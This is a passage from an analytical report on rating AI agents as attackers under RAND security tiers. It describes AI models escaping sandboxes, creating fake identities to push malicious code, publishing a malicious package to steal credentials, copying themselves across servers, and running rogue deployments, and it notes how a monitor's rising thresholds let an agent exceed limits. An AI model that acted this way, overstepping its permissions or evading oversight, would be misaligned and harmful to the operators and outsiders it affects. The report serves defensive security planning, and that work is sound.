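2. AI agents have authorized access.
3. An insider can do harm without intending to.
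4. AI agents are therefore an insider risk.

The first and third steps come from official US definitions. The National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, for instance, covers insiders who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The category is convenient for AI systems because, like a resource grade, it requires no judgement about intent.

For the second step, Pistillo and colleagues point to the US military, which now runs AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

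The memorandum also lists harmful behaviour in research settings, where models have blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues concede that models won't necessarily behave this way in real use, but their argument doesn't depend on such behaviour because its third step also covers mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a case between mistake and malice, in which agents with ordinary tasks exploited software flaws and disabled security defences when they met obstacles, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

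The argument for treating AI systems as insiders is convincing if it is limited to agents, which choose their own steps and can find a way around an obstacle. Authorized access and the ability to do unintended harm are not enough, because a faulty backup program with an administrator's password has both, and nobody would call it an insider. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the insider risk to the same planning and execution abilities that make agents useful at work.

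Meeting the memorandum's definition of an insider doesn't establish that an agent belongs in OC3. An agent that can read one inbox has authorized access, but much less than the senior researcher in RAND's example. A resource grade has to reflect how much the agent can reach, which a yes-or-no definition doesn't measure.

Researchers disagree about how closely AI systems resemble human insiders. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy "precise". It compares a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, to a loyal employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's aims and passes every audit until circumstances change. The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from the survey's definition of the agent as one that always behaves correctly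 when tested, and it doesn't show how many real agents fit that definition.

The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is more cautious. It describes misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside servers. For human insiders, the first draft has five sensitivity levels based on access to the most important models and infrastructure. Vetting and monitoring become stricter at each level, and the highest two require verified interviews with the person and their references.

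The draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against nation-states to cover much of the same threat. That may be true at a site built to SL5, but a company at SL3, the level RAND matches to insiders, lacks most of those defences. Operators could already sort AI models by what they can access, as with human insiders, even though reference interviews make no sense for a model.

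### Agents inside four AI developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents that were already insiders at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed whether they could set up a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

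The law firm Akerman, citing METR's findings, reports that the agents had permissions comparable to a human employee's. METR saw none of the four companies strictly limit all agents' permissions or make human review mandatory, though one company gave its agents separate logins with tailored limits. Separate logins matter for grading because an agent that uses an employee's account also gets access it doesn't need for its task. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving agents short-lived identities with permissions for only one task.

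Many of these agents would count as OC3 insiders if rated by their access. But a syndicate in the same category can keep up a campaign for months, while the agents could not have withstood a determined response from their own company. A defender who knew only their OC3 rating would have overestimated how long they could last.

METR's findings are limited because companies could leave the project without public notice and could redact non-public information. The assessment also covers only the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and agents have since taken on more of the work. Hobbhahn (2026) reports in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An assessor should therefore not assume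 that the limit METR found still holds.

### How an AI insider differs from a human one

Pistillo and colleagues say that AI models pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one, because of their access and their growing ability to act against an organization's wishes. This is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked file is equally public whoever leaked it, but a much less accurate one of defending against it. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI systems inside an organization combine "the hard parts of both" insiders and outsiders, because they have the wide access of staff and can act in the large numbers typical of outside attackers.

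The number of copies matters partly because copies of a model share dispositions and blind spots. Many companies require two people to approve a sensitive action, assuming that they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each reviewer approves a harmful action with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The chance that both approve it is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5%, two independent reviewers let through 0.25% of harmful actions. With a correlation of 0.5 they let through about 2.6%, and with perfect correlation 5%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. For this reason, Gekker and colleagues advise against relying on agents to review other agents.

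Shared dispositions also change the size of an incident. Imagine 1,000 employees who each have a 0.1% chance of turning against the company in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%, and most of those who do will act alone. Now imagine 1,000 copies of one model that would all turn against the company in the same situation, which has a 0.1% chance of arising that year. An incident is far less likely, but it would involve all 1,000 copies at once. Real agents would fall between these cases because they work on different tasks and see different information.

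Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, says that the self-styled "Swarm" that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had about a thousand members. Insider programmes that look for one troubled employee are poorly suited to an incident of that size. Shared dispositions do give the defender one advantage. A background check on one employee reveals almost nothing about the next, but a fault found in one copy of an AI system probably exists in the others, so a single correction may fix them all.

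Agents also leave less time to intervene. US insider programmes try to identify and engage people who seem to be on the way to a damaging act, which assumes that colleagues have time to notice. The hypothetical coding agent with 16 subagents could do up to 192 hours of work in one night. A weekly activity review might be enough for an employee who copies files over several years, but it would come too late for an agent that finishes before morning.

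A model has no debts, family or criminal record for an investigator to check. Pistillo and colleagues instead propose adversarial testing in conditions that resemble the intended use. This improves on a background check in one respect, because an operator can give the same model thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave. But unlike an employee's record, the results don't come from real life, and a model may behave differently in a test. Hobbhahn also warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are becoming less reliable.

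An outsider can try to take control of an AI agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent mistakes for instructions. In RAND's 2024 scores, bribing an employee was barely feasible for an amateur, but an amateur whose prompt injection works gets an insider's access without paying anyone.

Other differences favour the defender. Gekker and colleagues note that an agent can't plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook unless a person helps. Seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve unauthorized physical access, so an agent would need human help or control of a machine to use most of those seven.

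An operator can also revoke an agent's access at once, while a dismissed employee still remembers the company's secrets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to have an emergency brake for this purpose (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Revocation works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the agent does not control the accounts needed to stop it. The memorandum cites Terry Childs as a human example of an insider with such control. Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, had administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it.

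### What an OC3 grade tells a defender

The table below gives judgements about how some of RAND's SL3 measures would work against the two kinds of OC3 attacker and against an AI agent with an employee's access.

| SL3 measure | Crime syndicate | Employee | AI agent with an employee's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent software updates | Close known ways in | Help little if the employee uses only normal access | Close flaws the agent could use to widen its access |
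| Sweeps for unauthorized devices | Help if the syndicate gets someone into the building | Help | Help only if a person is assisting the agent |
| Approval by several parties | Limits what stolen accounts can do | Helps | Helps if the approvers are people, much less if they are copies of the agent |
| Interface that makes weights hard to copy | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Automated detection of unusual activity | Helps | Helps | Helps if the response is fast enough |
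| Insider threat programme | Helps little | Helps | Needs redesign, because it relies on vetting and engaging people |

Most of the measures are useful against the agent, so "OC3 because insider" guides defence better than a grade based on its budget. The coding agent's $500 budget suggests an amateur grade, which would be too low. A company that followed the OC3 grade would at least restrict the agent's access and require approval for sensitive actions.

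But RAND's reason for the grouping doesn't necessarily apply to AI systems. It is based on the cost of defending against human insiders, and nobody can make the same comparison for AI insiders until specific measures against them exist. The SL5 standard still lacks these measures.

The grade can also be too low. RAND assumes that insiders have less expertise than a syndicate, but a strong model may have both an employee's account and the skills of a professional hacking team. Nevo and colleagues base their OC3 scores on a composite of syndicate and employee that hardly any person matches. A strong AI agent could come close on the digital attacks, and running many copies could take it further.

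The same grade, OC3, is probably too high for a weak agent with narrow access. An agent that can read one inbox and one that can administer the whole network would both be "OC3 because insider", though restricting the first agent's account and logging what it reads may be enough defence. A grader should therefore keep OC3 as a prompt to consider insider defences, and record the agent's access next to it. For the coding agent, the entry could be "insider; can change the company's code; up to 16 subagents with the same access; no money to spend freely; operator can close the account".

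## Resources that change during one deployment

The entry for the coding agent, "insider; can change the company's code; no money to spend freely", is accurate at launch. An hour later an engineer may have given the agent another password, or the agent may have found one in a file. The main objection to grading AI systems by their starting affordances rests on changes like these:

1. A tier helps a defender only if it limits what the actor can bring to an attack.
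2. A starting grade records what an AI system has at the outset.
3. What the system has can change greatly within one deployment.
4. A starting grade therefore doesn't limit what the system can bring.

Someone could reject the first premise and use starting grades only to rank a company's AI systems, so that the security team reviews the best-equipped ones first. The grades would work for that, but the team couldn't use them to decide how much protection is enough.

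The second premise depends on the record being correct. The setup error in AISI's Zero Energy test shows that a record can be wrong from the start, but that is a different problem from a record going out of date.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that the change is upward and large enough to matter. An OC3 operation has roughly 56 times the labour of an OC2 operation, so an agent at the OC2 limit could multiply its labour tenfold and still fall short of OC3. A small gain in access can be enough, however, because a single password can turn an outsider into an insider.

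### Permissions and access

Operators make many of the changes themselves. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused in May 2025 to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but a year later that level of access was routine. Access grew over many deployments, so a grader who assessed each new deployment would have noticed the change.

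An agent can ask for more permission as it works. Anthropic's coding tool used to ask the user before each action, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of these were presumably for harmless steps, and users may be stricter about dangerous ones. But Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. The tool blocks an action until the user agrees, so each approval adds to what the agent can do. A grader who treats actions that require approval as unavailable will often be wrong within a day.

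Agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. Companies often run agents in a sandbox, which is supposed to block their access to other files, tools and networks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

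*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports much lower figures, probably from the same test. Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

If both sets of figures describe the same test, the higher set counts agents that got out, and the lower set counts those that went on to use what they found. The higher set matters more for a resource grade, because an agent with a way out of its sandbox has more affordances than its grade records, whether or not it uses them. The lower set is a better guide to how often harm might follow.

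Mythos 5 and its successor faced similar temptation to use outside resources, but one did so more than twelve times as often as the other. A grader therefore can't predict this kind of change in resources from the environment alone.

### Accounts

The clearest example of AI systems creating accounts for themselves comes from a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some aimed at real people.

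In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its sandbox. The agent had an internet connection from the start but acquired the fake identities later, so its list of accounts grew without any change by the operator. The identities also hid the agent's headcount, since one agent could look to the maintainer like several people who agreed with one another.

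Some of these gains outlasted the run that produced them. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts. They then had access to more than the first agent had when it began, even though AISI had provided nothing extra.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often after AISI told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the problem especially prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in other companies' models. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the July incident as a fault of one model that a newer release has removed.

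### Money and computing power

There is much less evidence that AI systems can obtain money. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the models' instructions in all four tests, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. A grader who copied the starting affordances from the test's description would have wrongly recorded that the models had no internet access.

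In one incident, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried and failed to find money for one. It then opened an account without paying and published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that gave the model access to a real security company's database.

The model's budget stayed at zero while its accounts and access grew considerably. A grader who used money as the main measure would not have changed the grade. The spending limit is still worth recording because it stopped the model from buying resources, but such a limit restricts what a model can acquire only if everything useful costs money.

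The March 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents lists acquiring computing power and money as one of five core tactics that such an agent would need. The agent might reserve capacity for long periods, buy graphics chips at retail, sign contracts with small suppliers, or take over computing power that belongs to others. An agent working for a person could leave the purchases to that person, though this would make the operation easier to trace. An agent acting for itself would have to manage all of it.

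These are expectations about future systems. According to the report, loss of control isn't likely with the earliest such agents, because a rogue agent would have to support itself while several parties tried to shut it down. For now, a large and lasting gain in money is the least well supported of the changes the third premise might include.

### Copies

More copies of a model provide more labour and can also provide more computers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get both for itself. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a server with a known kind of weakness and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The agent received no further help, and a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

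The Claude and GPT models in the study were available only as online services, so agents running on them could not access or copy their own weights. These agents instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an openly available model, while the Qwen agents copied their own weights. The table lists separately the runs in which a model refused the task.

| Model | Total runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
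|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

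Breaking in was easier than setting up the copy. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in 16% of them. Qwen3.6-35B gained control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. An agent's access may therefore grow well before working copies add to its labour.

The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 is for gaining a Qwen helper, not a second Opus. After a success, the deployment would contain two models of different ability, and a grade written as "resources, plus the model with its safeguards" would be out of date on both the resources and the model.

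Air and colleagues then tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a server in the United States, the American copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India. Each server had a different weakness. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

At launch, this agent had one machine that would cost $1 to $2 an hour to rent, well within the limits of an amateur operation. Less than three hours later, it had four machines on three continents. A fourfold increase in labour is about enough to move an operation from the OC1 limit to the OC2 limit, but would still leave it far below OC3.

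Further growth would depend heavily on the success rate. In the variant where copies launched the next attack themselves, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in about 6% of runs. If every copy attacked one new server an hour at that success rate, one copy would become about four after a day. At 33%, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B on a first server, one copy would become more than 900.

Such growth would need a steady supply of suitable servers, which is doubtful. The researchers gave each target one easy weakness and no defences, and they told the agent where to find the targets. Outside the laboratory, the agent would have to find servers that it could reach and break into, and that had powerful enough graphics chips. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. They also point out that capable models are getting smaller and that more servers have the necessary chips.

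### Losses

Resources can also shrink. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run, isolated the machines involved, and withdrawn internal access to its most capable models. Few human attackers could lose so much so quickly, because their equipment seldom belongs to the victim.

Losses don't support the objection, because a limit higher than the agent's current resources is still an upper limit. They do count against the assumption that an agent's resources only grow. A grader estimating the most an agent could have at any one time has to consider how soon somebody would take away what it gains.

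AISI acted quickly once it noticed the problem, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Stopping the runs didn't remove the agents' traces from GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them. An operator would have even less control over copies like those in the self-replication study, because each copy runs on its own server and doesn't depend on the machine where it started.

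### Tests and real deployments

Apart from the permissions that operators granted, all these gains occurred in tests, some of which affected no outsiders. O'Rahilly and Kaviani weakened their sandboxes on purpose, and Air and colleagues told their agents to break in and copy a model. Their results show what models can do, or will do when given an easy opportunity, but not how often models would do the same in ordinary deployments.

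The incidents at AISI and Anthropic are harder to classify. They affected real people and companies, but the models were told to solve a hacking challenge and ran without cyber safeguards. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI thinks models are more likely to go out of bounds when a task is nearly impossible, although some agents did so even when they had everything they needed. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

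The closest evidence from real use is in the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety document that accompanies the model. Anthropic reports that the model took certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task. A completion is one response from the model, and a long deployment can contain thousands. If the true rate were exactly 0.01% and the actions were independent, a deployment of 1,000 completions would have about a 10% chance of at least one such action. The true rate is lower, and many of these actions probably added nothing to the model's resources. Even so, a rate per response can make growth in resources look much rarer than it is per deployment.

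The incident rate in Anthropic's search for further cases also depends on which transcripts are counted. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew of, which involved seven runs. Many of the transcripts came from tests and training exercises in which a model had no chance to reach an outside system, and including them lowers the apparent rate. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet found three of the incidents, involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary customers, and both leave out smaller gains because they count only unauthorized access to real systems.

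Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore overstate the improvement.

This evidence shows that an AI system can gain access and accounts within a single run without the operator's knowledge, and that copying is possible under favourable conditions. It gives no reliable estimate of how often either happens in a normal deployment.

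### Human attackers gain access too

A defender of grading AI systems by their starting resources can answer that nearly every human attack also consists of gaining access the attacker didn't have at first. An amateur who starts with no way into a company, finds a password and ends up reading its mail still counts as an OC1 attacker.

This reply shows that the first premise is ambiguous. "What the actor can bring" could mean what goes into an attack, or it could include everything the attacker controls by the end. RAND's categories describe what goes in, and its feasibility scores estimate how far such an attacker could get. Access gained inside the target is therefore a result of the attack, not part of the attacker's grade. If an AI agent breaks into the company it is attacking and reads the customer database, that alone is no reason to raise its grade.

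The objection still applies to resources that an agent gains in one place and uses in another. Mythos 5 obtained login details from a system that had installed its package, then used them against a security company. The agent already had those credentials when it attacked the company, though it had launched without them. The fake identities at AISI were similar, because they were a means of reaching the target.

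Human attackers also gain resources as they go. A gang may rob one company to pay for an attack on another, or steal a supplier's password to get into the supplier's customers. But security experts have decades of experience with what gangs collect along the way. When RAND's experts estimated what an OC3 operation could do, they could draw on real syndicates that had begun with similar means. There is hardly any comparable record for AI agents, so a grader who knows what an agent starts with can predict much less about what it will end up with.

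### Budgets for the whole operation

Another reply disputes the second premise, because RAND counts people, money and time over the whole operation. On this view, an agent that begins with $500 and later obtains another $5,000 was running an OC2 operation all along, but the grader didn't know enough on the first day to assign that category.

This is a correct reading of RAND's definitions, and it helps a historian classify an attack after it has ended. A defender has to choose protection beforehand, so the reading's usefulness to them depends on how accurately anyone can forecast the total at launch.

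A human operation's total resources are often easy to forecast. A crime syndicate has a payroll and a history, and a lone amateur rarely gets a million dollars during an attack. For an AI agent without free access to money, the forecast depends on what the agent could earn, request or take. The coding agent's $500 pays only for tokens and hosting, and if the billing system enforces that limit, $500 is also a good forecast of the total. If the agent can request more money itself, the total depends on how carefully someone reviews its requests.

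Under RAND's method of counting, the objection becomes one about prediction. A starting grade covers only the resources the agent has at the start, so it remains true if the agent obtains more, but it does not grade the whole operation.

### Growth is uncommon

Most deployments stay within their limits, as 112 of the 122 runs did in AISI's July test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of the 10 exceptions to Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs. The tenth came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35. The five other models stayed within their limits in all 44 of their runs.

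This is a good reason not to assume that every AI system is about to acquire extensive resources. An operator with a limited security budget would waste money by securing each mail-sorting agent against what Mythos 5 did in its worst run.

It is a weaker answer to the objection itself. A tier is meant to describe the most an attacker can bring, so showing that most cases fall below that maximum doesn't refute it. Insider programmes, for example, have to plan for what a dishonest employee could take, even though most employees never steal anything.

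The number of deployments also matters, because an event that is very unlikely in any one deployment could happen every day at a company that runs many. A company might run 10,000 deployments a day, of which 1% have a weak sandbox with something useful outside it. If its agents behaved as they did in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.2 would use outside credentials or files about three times a day, and Mythos 5 would do so 39 times.

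Agents rarely gain resources during a deployment, and the cases where they did show when a starting grade is most likely to hold. Agents exceeded their limits when they had a difficult goal, an open connection and plenty of time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Grading only once is much safer for a five-minute task with no route to the internet.

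### Growth depends on capability

One could also answer that a weak model can't do much with an opportunity, and that testers can measure a model's strength. In the self-replication study, GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in 85 runs that it didn't refuse, so a grader could reasonably have assumed that a deployment of GPT-5.1 would not copy itself in this way. A resource grade already applies only to a stated model, so adding a measure of how well that model can gain resources seems a small step.

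This reply is persuasive for models that fail easy tests by a wide margin, but less so for models near the threshold. The success rate of the Claude Opus models rose from 6% to 81% between the releases of May 2025 and February 2026, so one version's result is weak evidence about the next version's. A model can also fail for reasons that later disappear. Air and colleagues made no special effort to adapt their software to any of the open models, and they think better software could raise the success rates.

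Capability tests also do not measure how likely a model is to seek more resources unprompted. The self-replication study cites earlier AISI evaluations in which models' ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but none tried to replicate spontaneously. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 misbehaved more severely in the four incidents than its pre-release checks had indicated.

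How much a system's resources grow also depends on its environment. Mythos 5 failed to get money but succeeded once it found a free service that the software library hadn't blocked. No test of the model alone could have predicted this, because it depended on somebody else's website. Measured capability therefore narrows the range of likely resource growth, but it sets a firm limit only when the model plainly lacks an ability that every route to more resources requires.

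### Speed, cost and copying

Human attackers have always gained access, opened accounts and found money, so for most resources AI systems differ from them in degree. The differences are large, however, and the tiers used for human attackers depend on resources changing slowly, more than their definitions suggest. If a syndicate needs months to build its infrastructure, its grade stays roughly right for months. Copying in the self-replication study took between 30 and 60 minutes, while the study cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At those speeds, an AI system's grade could be wrong for hundreds of copying cycles before anyone knew to revise it.

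A gang has to recruit and pay each new member, whereas a copy of an AI model on a hacked server is already trained and runs on electricity that the server's owner pays for.

The ability to copy itself comes closest to making an AI system different in kind from human attackers. A gang can't duplicate its best hacker, so as it grows, it tends to recruit weaker or less reliable people. An AI system that copies its own weights gets another agent with the same skills and goals, and that agent can make further copies.

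Copying distinguishes AI models from human attackers, but not from earlier malware. The Morris worm, a self-spreading program released in November 1988, infected thousands of computers within a day, or about a tenth of those then on the internet. Nobody could have predicted that from a list of its starting resources. However, the worm relied on a few fixed methods, so defenders who understood them could stop it, whereas the model that spread from Canada to India found a different weakness on each server.

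The objection therefore applies to only some deployments. The chat assistant has no tools and its session ends after an hour, so unless its user gives it something, the third premise is false for it and its starting grade does limit what it can bring. The coding agent's grade should last through its 12-hour overnight run if the sandbox holds and nobody approves a request for more access. The agent with $5,000 has a server, freedom to spend and 30 days. If it also has an open internet connection and runs a model as capable as those in the July test, its starting grade could be out of date on the first day.

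## Grading schemes that allow for change

A starting grade that may be wrong within a day can still guide a defender who knows which parts are likely to change, or when to stop relying on it. A grader can allow for such changes in four ways: by recording each resource separately, by giving the grade a date and a list of events that would invalidate it, by grading what the system could obtain as well as what it has, or by giving no grade at launch.

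Most 2026 proposals that use such methods deal with business risk or who may use an AI model. Their tiers don't correspond to RAND's, so it is safer for a grader to borrow their procedures than their numbers.

### A profile instead of a tier

A resource profile has separate entries for labour, money, infrastructure and access, much like the Sandia matrix for human attackers. If the operator of the coding agent raises its budget from $500 to $2,000, the grader changes the labour entry but not the access entry. The profile also shows both the agent's wide access and its small budget.

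*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part grading scheme for use at ExxonMobil. Its capability levels run from a model that recognizes patterns when called (C1) to a system that can run a whole operation (C5). Its levels of allowed autonomy run from single tasks that a person starts (A1) to decisions under policies people set in advance (A5). The capability level limits how much autonomy reviewers may consider. Reviewers then look for an autonomy level at which the risk is acceptable, and they redesign the application if the risk is too high even at A1.

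Rating capability and permission separately lets an operator reduce an agent's autonomy after an incident, or increase it after a good year, without reassessing the model. But a resource grade also needs a separate entry for affordances. An agent that finds a password in a file has gained an affordance, but neither rating changes, because the agent is no more capable than before and nobody has given it permission.

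*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft meant for banks, comes closer. It describes each deployment by how much the agent does without a person, the setting it works in, the kinds of action it can take, and the controls around it. It sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents, and each profile lists permitted and prohibited actions. In one example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it may not merge changes into the main code, deploy software or access secrets such as passwords.

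This scheme has no separate axis for money or the number of instances. Spending caps and session budgets appear among 55 possible controls, so someone grading resources would have to give money and the number of instances their own entries.

A security manager using a profile to decide between SL2 and SL3 still has to turn its several entries into one answer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) does this by taking the highest entry. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as its reach into other systems and whether people can undo its actions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. One of its examples, a system that advises on decisions, averages 1.42 but goes into the top tier because it may handle regulated data.

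This rule prevents low scores elsewhere from hiding a serious risk, but it also puts many agents in the top tier. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest. They anticipate the objection that the rule is too restrictive, and reply that early warnings help developers build in protections that make a product last. That may justify strict controls, but it doesn't make the tier more informative, because once an agent has one score of 3, no later increase can change its tier.

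Graders may also disagree about the scores. The framework's rubric gives a 3 for authority to act to a system with full authority to execute transactions, but the illustrative commerce agent, a type that makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 and falls in the middle tier. It is better to keep the whole profile and derive a tier from it only when a decision requires one.

### A date and a list of triggers

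A dated grade records its date, the model it covers and the events that invalidate it. For a resource grade, those events would include a new credential, a higher spending limit, more instances, a new network connection or a different model.

Hsu and colleagues' profile of their coding agent lasts for one month or until any material change to the model, its tools or its controls, whichever comes first. They also mention the opposite presumption, under which a profile lapses every few days unless somebody renews it. A month is a long time for an agent that can gain access within hours, so the changes that end a profile early matter much more than its expiry date.

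A trigger works only if somebody or something notices the event. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, argue that an inventory updated at the pace of human reviews can never keep up with agents whose connections and tools change as they run. They want software to change an agent's status automatically when its reasoning shifts, another agent it depends on fails, or its underlying model changes version.

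None of these events is a gain in resources. Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score also counts only the tools in an agent's declared toolset, so the score would not change if the agent found a password. A grader would have to add triggers for credentials, spending and instances.

They separate an agent's tier from the decision to block it, which is more useful. In their simulation of 17 agents, one agent's failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. A company could likewise pause an agent as soon as a trigger fires and work out its new resource grade afterwards.

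*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that could supply some of these triggers. It checks every tool call before it runs and keeps running totals during the task. The monitor blocks any call that would break a fixed rule. If a call would exceed a softer threshold for unusual behaviour, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. A soft threshold of 16 new instances would therefore rise to 24, 36 and then 54, so an agent could start 40 instances after three warnings. For this reason, limits on resources should be fixed rules. The monitor also cannot check calls that do not pass through it, which may include those from instances on newly rented servers.

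Triggers can also fire too often. Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common way of setting the alarm for shifts in reasoning flagged about 90% of the top-tier agents that were behaving normally. They avoided this with a different calibration, but if a company set its alarms badly, its staff would soon ignore them.

Some changes don't involve a new credential or setting. Hsu and colleagues place a deployment in autonomy tier T2 if a person approves every material action, and in T3 if the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. They assign the tier using approval logs as well as settings. If reviewers accept every proposal within seconds and without edits, the deployment counts as T3, even if the software still requires approval. The company can test its reviewers by inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many they catch.

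This is also a good test for resource grades, because an approval step limits an agent only if people sometimes refuse its requests. But Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established in practice which log patterns should move a deployment to another tier.

An operator's own logs may be missing, and outsiders such as regulators often can't see them. Bollinger and colleagues examined which signs of agent activity are visible from outside, and found that this depends on where the agent runs:

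| Deployment | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|
| In a company's own cloud environment | Almost nothing, except after mistakes such as an exposed dashboard |
| Inside a vendor's product | The vendor's general security, and any published list of software components |
| On a local machine, with the model at a provider | Network lookups and connections to the provider |
| Entirely on local hardware | Almost nothing, unless the agent contributes to public code |

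Bollinger and colleagues also sort the signs by the access an observer needs, and the most detailed evidence requires internal, legal or physical access. Signs visible from outside are therefore a poor main source of triggers for a company's own agents. They could help more when an agent begins using machines that its operator doesn't control. Even then, the amounts spent may be small, since Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could use about $75 of output tokens a day.

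The main weakness of a dated grade is the delay between a change and its discovery. Suppose 40 extra instances start at a random time and the company reviews its logs once a day. On average, the instances run for 12 hours before the review and do 480 hours of work, or 60 eight-hour days, which is four times the labour of an OC2 operation. Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay, but Hsu and colleagues accept that some risk remains between observations.

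### Grading what a system could obtain

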